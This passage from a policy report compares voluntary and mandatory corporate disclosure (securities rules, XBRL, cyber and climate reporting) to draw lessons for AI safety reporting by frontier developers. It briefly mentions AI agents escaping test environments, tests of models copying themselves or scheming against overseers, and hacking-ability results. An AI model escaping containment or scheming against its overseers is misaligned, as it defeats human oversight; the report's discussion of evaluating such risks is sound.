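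Friend and Randolph Westerfield objected that all 193 companies had already published their net income and a balance sheet. Investors who know a company's profits and assets may not learn much more from its sales figures. Benston's method also could not detect benefits that both groups shared, such as greater trust in published figures once officers were liable for them.

Benston also questioned whether there had been much fraud for compulsory disclosure to prevent. In 1969 he reported that a search of the literature had found only anecdotes of fraudulent accounts before 1933, and no American case in which a public accountant had been held criminally liable for fraud. Zhao and colleagues reply that a lack of convictions does not prove a lack of fraud. Convictions would also be rare if the law made fraud hard to prove.

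### A second look at the 1934 Act

Zhao and colleagues returned to Benston's approach with a broader measure of disclosure. They compared the 54 NYSE companies that had the worst overall scores with the 53 that had the best, before and after the Act. The legislators had blamed wild price swings on manipulation made possible by secrecy, so the main outcome was volatility, measured as the part of a share's price swings that general market movements do not explain.

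Volatility fell about 10% more among the worst disclosers than among the best between 1932 and 1936, excluding the months when the Act was coming into force. The worst disclosers' shares also became easier to trade, with smaller gaps between buying and selling prices and fewer days without a trade. The departure of risky companies cannot explain the result, because the study followed only companies that traded for at least a year both before and after the Act.

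But the result is fragile. It is statistically weaker in a comparison of the worst and best fifths of companies. When Zhao and colleagues sorted companies by whether they disclosed sales, as Benston had, they found no significant difference either. They also could not observe manipulation directly, so they inferred it from volatility, which has many other causes.

Two further checks support the same conclusion but are less convincing. Volatility fell 20% to 30% more for NYSE shares than for shares traded outside the exchanges, which the Act did not cover, but data to adjust for other differences between the groups were missing. A statistical search also found sudden changes in the whole market's volatility close to the dates of the two Acts. But in those years banks also closed, the value of the dollar changed and the recovery from the Depression began.

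The 1934 Act probably helped investors in the most secretive companies. For most NYSE companies, which already published a fair amount, nobody has shown a clear benefit.

### Extending the rules to smaller companies

Congress created a cleaner test in 1964, when it extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange). Listed companies had already followed the rules for 30 years, so they could serve as a comparison group.

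Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen published the best-known study of this change in 2006. From the law's first proposal until it took effect, shares in the over-the-counter companies it affected most returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of unaffected listed companies, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. The over-the-counter shares also returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply.

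These large effects suggest that many companies had been disclosing less than their shareholders wanted. But Greenstone and his co-authors could not tell how much of the gain was new value and how much was a transfer from insiders who could no longer profit at outsiders' expense. Such a transfer may be fair, but it does not make society as a whole richer.

When disclosure rules were later extended to companies that could barely afford to comply, many left their market instead. From 1999, companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for small companies, had to file reports with the SEC or be removed from it. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in 2005 that more than 2,600 companies left, about three-quarters of those that had not already been filing. Most moved to the Pink Sheets, a market that did not require reports, where their shares became harder to trade.

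Companies that had already been filing faced no new requirements, yet their share prices rose and their shares became easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz suggest that the rule benefited them indirectly, perhaps because investors trusted the market more once the companies that did not disclose had left. Shareholders in the departing companies got no new information and a worse market for their shares, a harm that a study of only the remaining companies would have missed.

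Research on loosening the rules is also mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that lighter disclosure requirements for small, growing companies raised their value and encouraged more of them to go public. They also cite a study by Ulf Brüggemann and co-authors that found over-the-counter markets work less well where requirements are lower. Reporting costs do not shrink in proportion to company size, so a rule that is worthwhile for a large company can be ruinous for a small one.

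AI developers could avoid a costly rule in similar ways. A developer might keep its training runs just below a legal threshold, or use a model only in-house if the duty to report begins at release. Anyone judging a disclosure law would need to count the developers and models that fall outside it as well as the reports it produces.

### Should companies choose their own rules?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thought the weak evidence for the SEC's rules justified ending its monopoly. In *Empowering Investors* (1998), she proposed letting each company choose to be governed by the securities law of the SEC, a state or a foreign country. Investors would pay less for shares under lax rules, so companies would have a reason to choose rules that investors valued, and regulators would compete to write them.

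Merritt Fox replied in *Retaining Mandatory Securities Disclosure* (1999) that companies would disclose too little even if their managers served shareholders perfectly, because they would not count the gains to rivals, suppliers and customers. They would therefore pick rules that require less disclosure than is best for the economy, and regulators competing for their business would offer such rules.

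Romano answered that large investors own shares in many companies. If disclosure harms one company but benefits its rival, an investor who owns both may gain overall and should favour rules that require disclosure. She also noted that some companies voluntarily disclose more than the law requires.

Her answer works best when the benefits of disclosure go to other companies with the same shareholders. It works less well when they go to customers or bystanders, because shareholders' portfolios don't include those gains. Much of the benefit of an AI incident report would go to customers and bystanders, so Fox's argument applies more strongly to AI safety than to the securities rules he was defending.

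### Making quarterly reports optional

In May 2026 the SEC proposed giving companies a limited choice over how often they report. They could replace their three quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one, Form 10-S, and would still file an annual report. Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains that the new form would have essentially the same content as a quarterly report, including a review by independent auditors. A company would make this choice each year and could not switch partway through the year to avoid reporting a bad quarter.

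The proposal was not yet law in late November 2026. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that final rules are expected in early 2027. The board that oversees company auditors may also change its own rules to make half-yearly reporting easier, according to *PCAOB To Consider Easing Path To Semiannual Reporting* (Corso, 2026).

The SEC has several times changed how often companies must report. According to its proposal *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the agency began requiring quarterly figures from some companies in 1946, mainly for sales and revenue, and stopped in 1953. In 1955 it began requiring a half-yearly report with a few income figures and no commentary. It returned to quarterly reports in 1970, with more detail and uniform standards for all the companies covered, and later added requirements such as an accountant's review.

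Supporters of the SEC's 2026 proposal to permit semiannual reporting emphasise lower costs and more freedom for companies. In Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that rigid rules have stopped companies and their investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. The SEC expects a company to save a net amount of about $198,000 a year, according to Jones Day. Alquist and Lewis (2026), in *Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*, compare about $394 million a year in monetised benefits across all companies with about $159 million in costs.

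Atkins also wants more companies to go public. According to A&O Shearman, the number of companies listed on US exchanges has fallen from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700. Quarterly reporting cannot be the main reason, because it had already been compulsory for 27 years by 1997. It may still add to the burdens that discourage small companies from listing.

Investors' groups mostly oppose the change. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, which represent or certify financial professionals, warn that it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026) describes a survey in which most investors preferred quarterly reports. A group of Wharton professors think that the proposal overstates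 the benefits and understates the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, claims that the proposal drew more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The count shows many people were willing to object, but the comments are not a representative sample because the campaign offered its supporters a two-minute way to submit them. According to the campaign, SEC Chairman Atkins attributes the letters to a misunderstanding of the proposal.

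Many companies that switch to semiannual reporting would probably keep publishing quarterly figures, at least at first, because regular figures help them talk to investors, raise capital and open the periods in which insiders may trade, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Britain's experience may support this prediction. Fewer than 10% of UK companies stopped their quarterly updates after a similar change in 2014, according to *SEC plans rule allowing companies to choose semiannual reporting*, though the article does not give the basis for the figure.

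Even if companies do continue reporting quarterly, the mandate may still have been needed. These companies have reported quarterly for decades, so they already have the accounting systems, and their investors are used to quarterly reports and would notice if they stopped. The mandate helped create those expectations, so reporting that continues after repeal is weak evidence of how much companies would have disclosed if the rule had never existed.

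Voluntary updates may also keep the timing of the old reports but lose their content and format. A quarterly filing includes financial statements that an independent accountant has reviewed, along with sections on legal proceedings and changes in risk. A company that reports voluntarily could publish sales and profit in a press release and leave out the rest. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that more options may make the market less standardised. Investors would then find it harder to compare companies, even if every company still published each quarter.

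The reversal of a rule may not last either. The SEC dropped quarterly reports in 1953 and brought them back 17 years later. A&O Shearman is not sure that the current reforms will outlast the present administration. If the rule keeps changing, companies will have to pay for each change, and researchers will have less time to observe the effects of any one version.

### What share prices cannot measure

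These studies measure benefits to investors through returns, volatility and ease of trading. A safety rule is meant to reduce harm, and its effect on share prices could be a misleading measure of whether it does. If a law made a developer reveal that its agents often escape from their test environments, customers might leave and the share price might fall, even as outsiders became safer because they could prepare. A rule that produced reassuring but empty reports might raise the share price without preventing any accidents.

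The statistical methods are also hard to apply to AI developers. Zhao and colleagues started with 523 companies and found a clear effect only among about 100 at the extremes. There are far fewer frontier developers, their models change every few months, and any without publicly traded shares have no share price to study. Even a very useful disclosure law might therefore have no statistically detectable effect.

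The research on data breach laws that Wei and Heim cite comes closer to what a safety regulator needs, because it counted consumer complaints. For AI, one comparable measure would be how often a weakness that one developer has reported later causes an incident at another. A regulator would need a baseline from before the law took effect, and could estimate it only from voluntary reports. Compulsory reporting would probably raise the number of known incidents even if AI systems were failing less often.

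## How have voluntary schemes prepared mandatory securities rules?

Several American disclosure rules began as voluntary practices. The SEC let volunteers file electronically from 1984 and began requiring it in 1993. In 2005 it let companies add machine-readable labels to their financial statements, and it made the labels compulsory from 2009. Companies were publishing climate reports long before the SEC adopted a climate rule in 2024.

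*Dynamic Disclosure*, a 2022 *Texas Law Review* article by law professor Lisa Fairfax, argues that voluntary reports normally provide a starting point for mandatory rules and then fill gaps in those rules. The article is about ESG reporting, which covers a company's environmental, social and governance record, from greenhouse gas emissions to workplace safety and executive pay. Fairfax wants some ESG disclosure to be mandatory, but she thinks voluntary and mandatory disclosure depend on each other. Scholars have mostly debated which is better, as if choosing one meant giving up the other.

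### Experiments and gaps

Before regulators require many companies to report the same information, they need to know what is worth reporting. Fairfax describes voluntary reporting as a laboratory for finding this out. Companies try different measures, investors press for the ones they find useful, and some become widely used. She writes that businesses and investors took almost three decades to agree enough on good practice in climate reporting for the SEC to propose common requirements.

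Voluntary reporting also gives companies time to learn. A company that has never measured its emissions needs staff, methods and internal checks before it can publish reliable figures. Rules usually include a phase-in for this reason, applying a new duty to some companies or items first and to the rest later. Fairfax regards a phase-in as simply a longer period of voluntary disclosure. Reporting does remain legally voluntary until the duty applies, but a company that must report in two years has more reason to practise the required format than one with no deadline, which may try something else or do nothing.

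Rules leave gaps partly because agencies write them slowly. An agency has to draft a proposal, collect comments and respond to them, and it must repeat most of that process to change the rule. For a long time, the SEC specifically required only one fact about a company's workforce, the number of people it employed. Investors wanted more, and companies provided it outside their official filings. According to Fairfax, a company's filing might typically contain one general paragraph about its workforce, while its ESG report has several detailed pages. Companies also keep volunteering information after some disclosure becomes mandatory. Securities law requires certain facts about executive pay and company boards, and many companies publish more about both on their websites.

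The share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that published a voluntary ESG report rose from under 20% in 2011 to 90% in 2019. The quality of the reports did not improve as quickly. In 2013, a quarter of the world's largest companies corrected figures from their earlier voluntary reports. Fairfax thinks this understates the errors, because there was little oversight to catch them. In a study by the US Government Accountability Office, 86% of institutional investors were sceptical of voluntary ESG disclosures.

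Investors also found the reports hard to compare. A company could choose among several frameworks, use only part of one, or change its measures from one year to the next. It could publish its record on diversity but not on worker safety. Three frameworks became more popular than the rest, and in 2021 a new international board set out to write a common standard. But these frameworks were voluntary, and many companies still used them selectively or ignored them.

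This is partly because companies take voluntary statements less seriously. They can be liable for misleading investors on a website as well as in an official filing, but studies Fairfax cites suggest they see less risk in voluntary statements and take less care with them. Marketing departments used to control much of what companies put on their websites, often without the board or the lawyers knowing what it said.

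Fairfax shows that voluntary reports came before the SEC's rules and that the SEC borrowed from them. It is harder to tell whether the resulting rules were better than ones the SEC could have written without waiting for those reports. The history of electronic filing can be examined more closely because the SEC organised the trials itself and explained what it changed afterwards.

### Format: electronic filing and tagged accounts

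In 1984 the SEC opened a pilot of EDGAR, its electronic filing system, to companies that volunteered. The pilot tested only whether companies and the agency could exchange documents by computer, and companies still had to disclose the same facts at the same times. The SEC began requiring electronic filing in 1993 and phased companies in by group until May 1996.

A computer program may be unable to identify which number in an electronic document is a company's revenue. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) solves this by giving each figure a tag from a shared list. Where no standard tag fits, a company can create its own, called an extension. A company that reports "operating revenues", for example, may have to adapt a standard tag labelled "net revenues".

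The SEC tested XBRL tagging with volunteers before making it compulsory (SEC, 2009). It began studying the format in 2004 and opened a voluntary programme the next year. Volunteers filed their accounts in the ordinary way and added a tagged copy. More than 100 companies from a wide range of industries took part, and their publicly held shares were worth over $2 trillion in total, or roughly $20 billion per company on average. Some volunteers may have been small, but the SEC probably learned much more about very large companies than about the small ones that would later have to comply.

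In January 2006 the SEC encouraged companies to volunteer by offering participants faster review of some of their filings. It also limited their liability. A volunteer could still face a fraud case, but its senior officers did not have to certify the tagged copy. If the tagged copy differed from the official accounts by mistake, the SEC would treat it as matching, as long as the company had made a reasonable attempt in good faith and corrected the error as soon as it reasonably could.

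The original list of tags lacked a full set for the footnotes to the accounts, where companies explain and break down the main figures. In 2006 the SEC hired XBRL US, a non-profit, to develop a fuller list, which volunteers, investors and accountants helped refine. One participant in the trial expected later submissions to cost much less than the first.

The rule kept the format and much of the protection from liability, but it tightened the timing and asked for more detail.

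| | Voluntary programme, from 2005 | Compulsory filing, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| When the tagged copy is due | At any time | With the ordinary filing, except for a 30-day grace period for the first copy and the first with detailed footnotes |
| Footnotes | Not included | One block of text each in the first year, separate amounts from the second |
| Legal status of the copy | Supplement to the official filing | Part of the official filing |
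| Liability for honest errors | Limited throughout | Limited for a company's first 24 months, and no later than October 2014 |
| Certification by officers | Not needed | Not needed |

Companies with more than $5 billion of publicly held shares had to start tagging their accounts for periods ending on or after 15 June 2009. Other large companies followed a year later. The remaining companies that used American accounting standards, including small ones, joined in 2011. The SEC had scheduled foreign companies that used international standards for the same year, but in April 2011 its staff excused them until the agency specified a list of tags for them. It did so in March 2017. A company could start before its date and stop again.

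The SEC did not require tags for executive pay or for management's discussion of results, because it wanted more experience with the format first. It kept the ordinary filing alongside the tagged one because it thought each format had its own uses. It also wanted to see how useful and costly tagging was before considering dropping the older formats. Companies could send a test submission to find errors before filing. A company that missed the deadline for its tagged copy could not use a quicker procedure for selling new shares until it filed. This penalty gave companies a strong reason to comply, and they could end it within a day.

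The voluntary programme had not tested whether companies could meet the deadline, because volunteers could send the tagged copy whenever they liked. The SEC still cited its experience with the volunteers when it concluded that companies would have enough time. The grace periods reduced the harm that an error in this conclusion could cause.

Some commenters on the proposal wanted tagging to stay voluntary because they saw little demand for it. The SEC replied that requiring every company to use the format would encourage software firms to build better and cheaper tools. This reply makes sense for a data format, because tagged accounts from 100 companies are of limited use to an investor who wants to compare thousands. Low demand during the trial therefore did not mean that demand would stay low afterwards. The argument would be less convincing for a disclosure that is useful on its own, such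 as a warning about a particular danger.

About 8,200 American financial institutions had also been using XBRL for their quarterly reports to regulators since 2006. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found that the share of reports that did not fully meet its filing requirements fell from 30% to zero. But these reports use a fixed form, while companies have much more freedom in how they present their accounts.

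Tagging company accounts proved more error-prone. Jon Bartley, Al Chen and Eileen Taylor compared early volunteers' tagged copies with their official accounts and found many errors in 2006 and fewer in 2008. When filing became compulsory, Roger Debreceny and colleagues found errors in about a quarter of the first filings, even though these came from the country's largest companies. Hui Du, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Xiaochuan Zheng later examined more than 4,500 filings with errors and found that the number of errors per filing fell over time. Volunteers had learned to tag more accurately, but many companies had not taken part and still had to learn. The limited liability gave them time to do so, but meant that investors could not fully trust the tagged data at first.

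Company-specific tags, called extensions, caused a separate problem because accounts with many of them are hard to compare. Commenters had warned about this before the rule took effect. The SEC planned to add common extensions to the standard list each year, which would let the form adapt to things nobody had foreseen. A standard form for AI incidents could include an "other" category for the same purpose.

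The SEC still adjusts duties to a company's size, sometimes permanently. According to A&O Shearman, it has proposed raising the threshold for full disclosure from $700 million to $2 billion, which would leave about 81% of reporting companies below it. Newly public companies would have at least five years before the full requirements applied. A company that stayed below the new threshold would be permanently exempt from some requirements, whereas the XBRL phase-in only gave small companies more time to comply.

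### Timing: cyberattacks

The SEC gained years of experience with cyberattack disclosure under guidance that set no deadline. In October 2011, its staff explained in guidance that companies' existing duties to disclose important risks and events could cover cyberattacks, although no rule mentioned them by name. The SEC's commissioners issued fuller guidance in February 2018. Under both documents, each company had to judge whether an attack was important enough to disclose and, if it was, had considerable freedom over when and where to describe it.

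This regime was only partly voluntary, because a company that misled investors about a serious cyberattack could already be breaking the law. But it let the SEC observe for a long time what companies did without a specific reporting duty. When the SEC later proposed such a duty, it argued that companies were disclosing attacks inconsistently and probably too seldom.

The SEC's July 2023 rule kept materiality as the test. A company that decides a cyberattack is material must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for urgent company news. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its actual or likely effects on the company. If the company does not yet have some of these facts, it must add them in a later amendment. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and it can delay the report if the US attorney general finds that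 publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Most companies had to comply from December 2023, and smaller ones from June 2024.

If a disclosure deadline starts only when a company judges an attack to be material, the company has a reason to delay that judgment. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide whether an attack is material "without unreasonable delay" after they discover it.

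In the first months, however, the more visible problem was that many companies filed under the new heading before they had found an attack to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft used it to report that state-backed hackers had read some employees' emails. The company said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances were likely to be affected. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report a few days later. Companies had reason to be cautious, because a late report could bring an enforcement case, while an early report about a minor attack probably carried little risk.

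The result was confusing for investors because the heading on the form was "Material Cybersecurity Incidents". In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to use that heading only for attacks they had found to be material. They could report other attacks under a general heading on the same form, then file again under the cybersecurity heading if an attack later proved material. He emphasised that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports.

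The correction was quick and easy because a suitable heading already existed and the SEC did not have to amend the rule. It might have been unnecessary if the SEC had first tried the new form with volunteers. From the 12 years of guidance, the SEC could learn how companies exercised discretion, but not how nervous companies would behave when they faced a short deadline and a specific heading at the same time. A trial without the deadline can miss the behaviour that the deadline causes, and the same would be true of a trial of AI incident reports.

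### Content: climate reporting

Climate reporting had by far the longest voluntary trial, but no federal rule written specifically for it has taken effect. In 2010 the SEC issued guidance on how existing disclosure duties applied to climate change. Companies did most of their experimenting outside SEC filings, using frameworks from private and international bodies. These included the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose recommendations cover how a company governs, manages and measures climate risks.

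The SEC drew heavily on this experience when it proposed a climate rule in March 2022. The proposal covered how companies manage climate risks, how those risks affect their business, and three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers, customers and the rest of its value chain.

The final rule, adopted in March 2024, required less than the proposal. The SEC dropped Scope 3 reporting, which depends on information a company may be unable to get. Larger companies would have had to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions only if these were material, while smaller companies and many newly public ones would not have had to report emissions at all, according to Mondaq's *2026 SEC And Corporate Governance Update*. The rule would still have required outside checks on some emissions figures,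 information about any internal carbon price, and a note in the audited accounts on the effects of severe weather, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*.

Opponents went to court almost immediately, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025, after a change of administration. The appeals court left the case on hold and told the SEC to decide what to do with the rule. In May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind it. The agency received more than 19,000 comments, most of them form letters, and told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). Until the SEC makes a final decision, the rule remains suspended and the 2010 guidance still applies.

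The SEC now says that it never had the legal authority to adopt its climate disclosure rule, and that the rule was bad policy in any case. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* quotes the agency's objection to "dozens of pages of highly specific disclosure rules solely about climate-related matters", which would apply to almost every public company. The SEC would rather let each company decide which climate facts are material to its business. Commissioner Mark Uyeda added that financial regulators should keep to subjects they understand.

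The objection to detail conflicts with the reason for having a rule, which is to make reports comparable. Fairfax points out that a mandate can be flexible or it can make reports comparable, but the same requirement will rarely do both well. If each company reports whatever it considers material, its report may suit its own circumstances but be impossible to compare with its rival's, as the voluntary period had already shown. Voluntary reporting could not settle whether the SEC was entitled to require the reports, which was a question for courts and politicians.

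Fairfax warned in 2022 that a court might strike down the climate rule or a later SEC might repeal it, so she urged people who wanted a mandate not to neglect voluntary reports, which might be all they would have. Her warning looks sensible now. Companies, investors and the SEC spent decades preparing for a rule that has not taken effect, which is also a reason to be careful with the idea of a springboard.

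#### Places that went further

California passed its mandate first and left many of the details for later. A state law, SB 253, requires American companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. According to Mondaq, the state's air regulator approved the detailed regulation in February 2026, submitted it for legal review in May, withdrew it in June to clarify it, and had not resubmitted it by the end of August. The working deadline for the first reports was 10 November.

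The regulator planned to be lenient in the first year. On 1 September it opened an online system where companies could submit their figures voluntarily before the regulation was final. A company that had neither collected emissions data nor planned to do so by December 2024 could send a letter saying so instead. Staff were already considering stricter requirements for later years, including outside checks and reporting on five specific categories of Scope 3 emissions. The first year is in effect a trial within California's mandate. Companies know that reporting will be required, which they could not be sure of under a purely voluntary scheme, but they have to build their reporting systems while the instructions are still changing.

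Britain moved from guidance to a "comply or explain" rule and has decided to keep that approach. In 2020 its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told one class of listed companies to follow the TCFD framework or explain why they had not, and it later extended the rule to others. In January 2026 it proposed making a newer climate standard compulsory. It dropped that plan from its final rules after respondents questioned whether the requirement was proportionate and whether it would make Britain less competitive, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain's financial regulator scales back corporate climate rules* (2026).

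The FCA's review of 2025 annual reports found that 92% of companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, complied with the TCFD framework. Companies seem to usually follow a standard if the alternative is to explain themselves in public, but the 92% cannot show how many would comply under the FCA's rule alone. Since 2022, separate British legislation has required many large companies to make similar climate disclosures. The 92% also doesn't measure how accurate the companies' figures are.

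Other mandates have gone ahead with generous phase-ins. Australia's 2024 law started with the largest companies in January 2025 and scheduled two groups of smaller ones for 2026 and 2027. For the first few years, it also protects companies from private lawsuits over their most uncertain statements, such as those about Scope 3 emissions. The European Union adopted a much broader reporting law in 2022, then narrowed it before most companies had filed their first report.

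Two studies provide some evidence of what mandates add to voluntary disclosure. Britain began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) found that these companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than similar companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. The study is valuable because it measured the harm that people wanted to reduce, which cannot be measured from share prices. Philipp Krueger and colleagues (2024) studied ESG disclosure mandates around the world and found that shares became easier to trade after a mandate. The effect was strongest where a government body imposed the requirement and companies had to disclose rather than explain why they had not.

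These results suggest that Britain and the United States have lost some benefit by not adopting a mandate. They do not show that the long voluntary period was unnecessary, since the British emissions rule relied on measurement methods that companies had been using for years.

### Do companies volunteer to keep regulators away?

Fairfax's account assumes that voluntary disclosure leads towards regulation, but companies might disclose voluntarily to prevent it. If an industry can point to many published reports, legislators may decide that other matters are more urgent.

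A company's incentive to report voluntarily depends on how many companies are in its industry. Suppose a mandate would cost each company 10, a voluntary report costs 3, and the regulator will hold off only if enough companies report. In an industry of five companies where the regulator expects all five to report, a company that drops out saves 3 but brings on a mandate that costs it 10, so it is better off reporting. In an industry of 500 where the regulator would be satisfied with 400 reports, a single company can usually save 3 by staying silent and relying on the others, without changing the outcome. Voluntary disclosure to avoid regulation should therefore be more common in small industries. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it looks more like the industry of five.

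Erin Reid and Michael Toffel (2009) found some support for this explanation among S&P 500 companies that investors had asked to disclose their climate strategies. Companies were more likely to answer publicly if they faced a threat of climate regulation, or if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or others in their industry. Regulation was thus only one source of pressure, and investors could produce a similar response without the power to write rules.

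Investor pressure seems to explain the growth of ESG reports better than the prospect of an SEC mandate does. The share of S&P 500 companies publishing these reports rose from under 20% to 90%. Nearly all of that rise came before 2020, when, by Fairfax's account, the SEC ranged from reluctant to openly hostile toward mandatory ESG disclosure. American companies may have worried about state or foreign rules, but an imminent SEC mandate cannot have been their main reason for reporting. During the same period, large investors were announcing what they expected companies to report and voting their shares accordingly.

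The XBRL trial is even harder to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, because the volunteers helped the SEC improve its list of tags and gave it evidence that the system worked. A company that wanted to prevent compulsory tagging would have done better to stay out. Some volunteers may have hoped to influence the eventual rule rather than prevent it. A regulator can benefit from that motive, provided it remembers that companies with other needs are not taking part.

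Companies seem to want to keep their disclosures out of official filings. According to an SEC commissioner whom Fairfax quotes, when SEC staff asked companies for fuller climate disclosure, the companies generally replied that the information was largely immaterial and did not belong in those filings. Many large companies were discussing the same subjects at length on their own websites. They could have been trying to head off a mandate or, equally, to avoid the greater legal risk of an official filing, and their replies alone don't show which.

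The retreat of climate regulation offers a better test of companies' motives. If they published climate reports mainly to avoid regulation by the SEC, they should publish fewer or less informative ones now that the SEC is trying to repeal its rule. The FCA's 92% figure came from annual reports for 2025, before the FCA dropped its plan, so it can't show how British companies responded to that decision. The next few years of reports will provide more evidence, though California's law will keep some American companies reporting whatever their motives, and political hostility to ESG may lead others to say less.

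Companies that hope to avoid a mandate have reason to prepare unusually good reports during a regulator's trial. The regulator can still learn from these reports which questions are clear, how long the answers take to prepare and whether readers can use the format. But the reports are a poor guide to how many companies would keep reporting, and how candidly, once the threat of a rule had gone.

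## What have AI developers published about safety evaluations of their own accord?

From about 2019 until California's law took effect in January 2026, American AI developers mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about their safety tests. They tried several kinds of report, copied some of each other's ideas and abandoned others. Research groups have since scored these disclosures, but the scores are easy to misread.

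### From model cards to safety frameworks

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every machine-learning model should come with a "model card", a short sheet stating what the model was for, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and gave its error rates by age and gender.

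The system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, discussed whether the model could help someone obtain weapons and what safeguards OpenAI had added. It also described how an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources.

The White House included this practice in a set of voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and it covered a model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best, so a company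 could release a weaker model without a report and still meet the commitment.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published one shortly before that deadline, and xAI published a draft.

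Other signatories missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026. Of these four, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had signed the pledge, which set no penalty for missing the deadline.

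### What California made compulsory

California's law, SB 53, makes some of these promises legally binding. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented it as a way to codify the companies' commitments and create a level playing field. The largest developers must now publish safety frameworks and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect trade secrets, and report critical safety incidents. Wiener's office described the public disclosures as more high-level than those developers make privately to regulators under the EU's AI Act.

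Much of what makes an evaluation report informative is still voluntary. A developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to probe the model and how much of the method to explain. As Charnock and colleagues note, the law does not directly require external evaluation.

The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. A framework from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than one from 2023 of what a company would publish voluntarily.

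### How the reports differ

The table compares five developers. The 2026 columns give the judgments of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The 2025 columns come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which examined each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

| Developer | Risks tested (2026) | Grade for risk assessment (2026) | Published risk results at release (2025) | Named its contracted outside testers (2025) |
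|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong on automated AI research and on models that scheme against their overseers | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Broadest range | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Less detail in its model cards | C+ | No | No |
| Meta | No tests of manipulation | D+ | No | No |
| xAI | No data on automated AI research | D- | No | No |

The three leading companies use similar methods. They test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, because a poor score from the public version might only show that it refused to try. They also give the model software tools that help it complete long tasks. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which is closer to what a government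 would want to know than the model's score on a quiz.

Outside testing is harder to judge from a card. OpenAI has the most varied outside testers, but both it and Google DeepMind offer testers payment, and the reviewers doubted how independent such testing can be. They criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit and little outside testing. Skilled testers have to be paid by somebody, and payment does not make their results wrong. But cards often omit who paid the testers and whether they could publish unfavourable results without permission, which readers need to know.

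#### Timing

Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 developers tested a model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. The four were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

In several well-known cases from 2025, developers released a model without publishing a model card or system card at the time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in late August.

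Google explained that its early release was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The White House commitments defined the models they covered narrowly, so OpenAI may well have kept its promise. But outsiders could already use both models, so any risks they posed had already begun. A rule that requires a report "at release" has to define release so that companies don't choose their own definitions.

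Developers can also publish test results before releasing a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic did this with Mythos, publishing detailed results that showed a large jump in hacking ability. This gave other people time to prepare, which a report on release day would not have done.

#### Format

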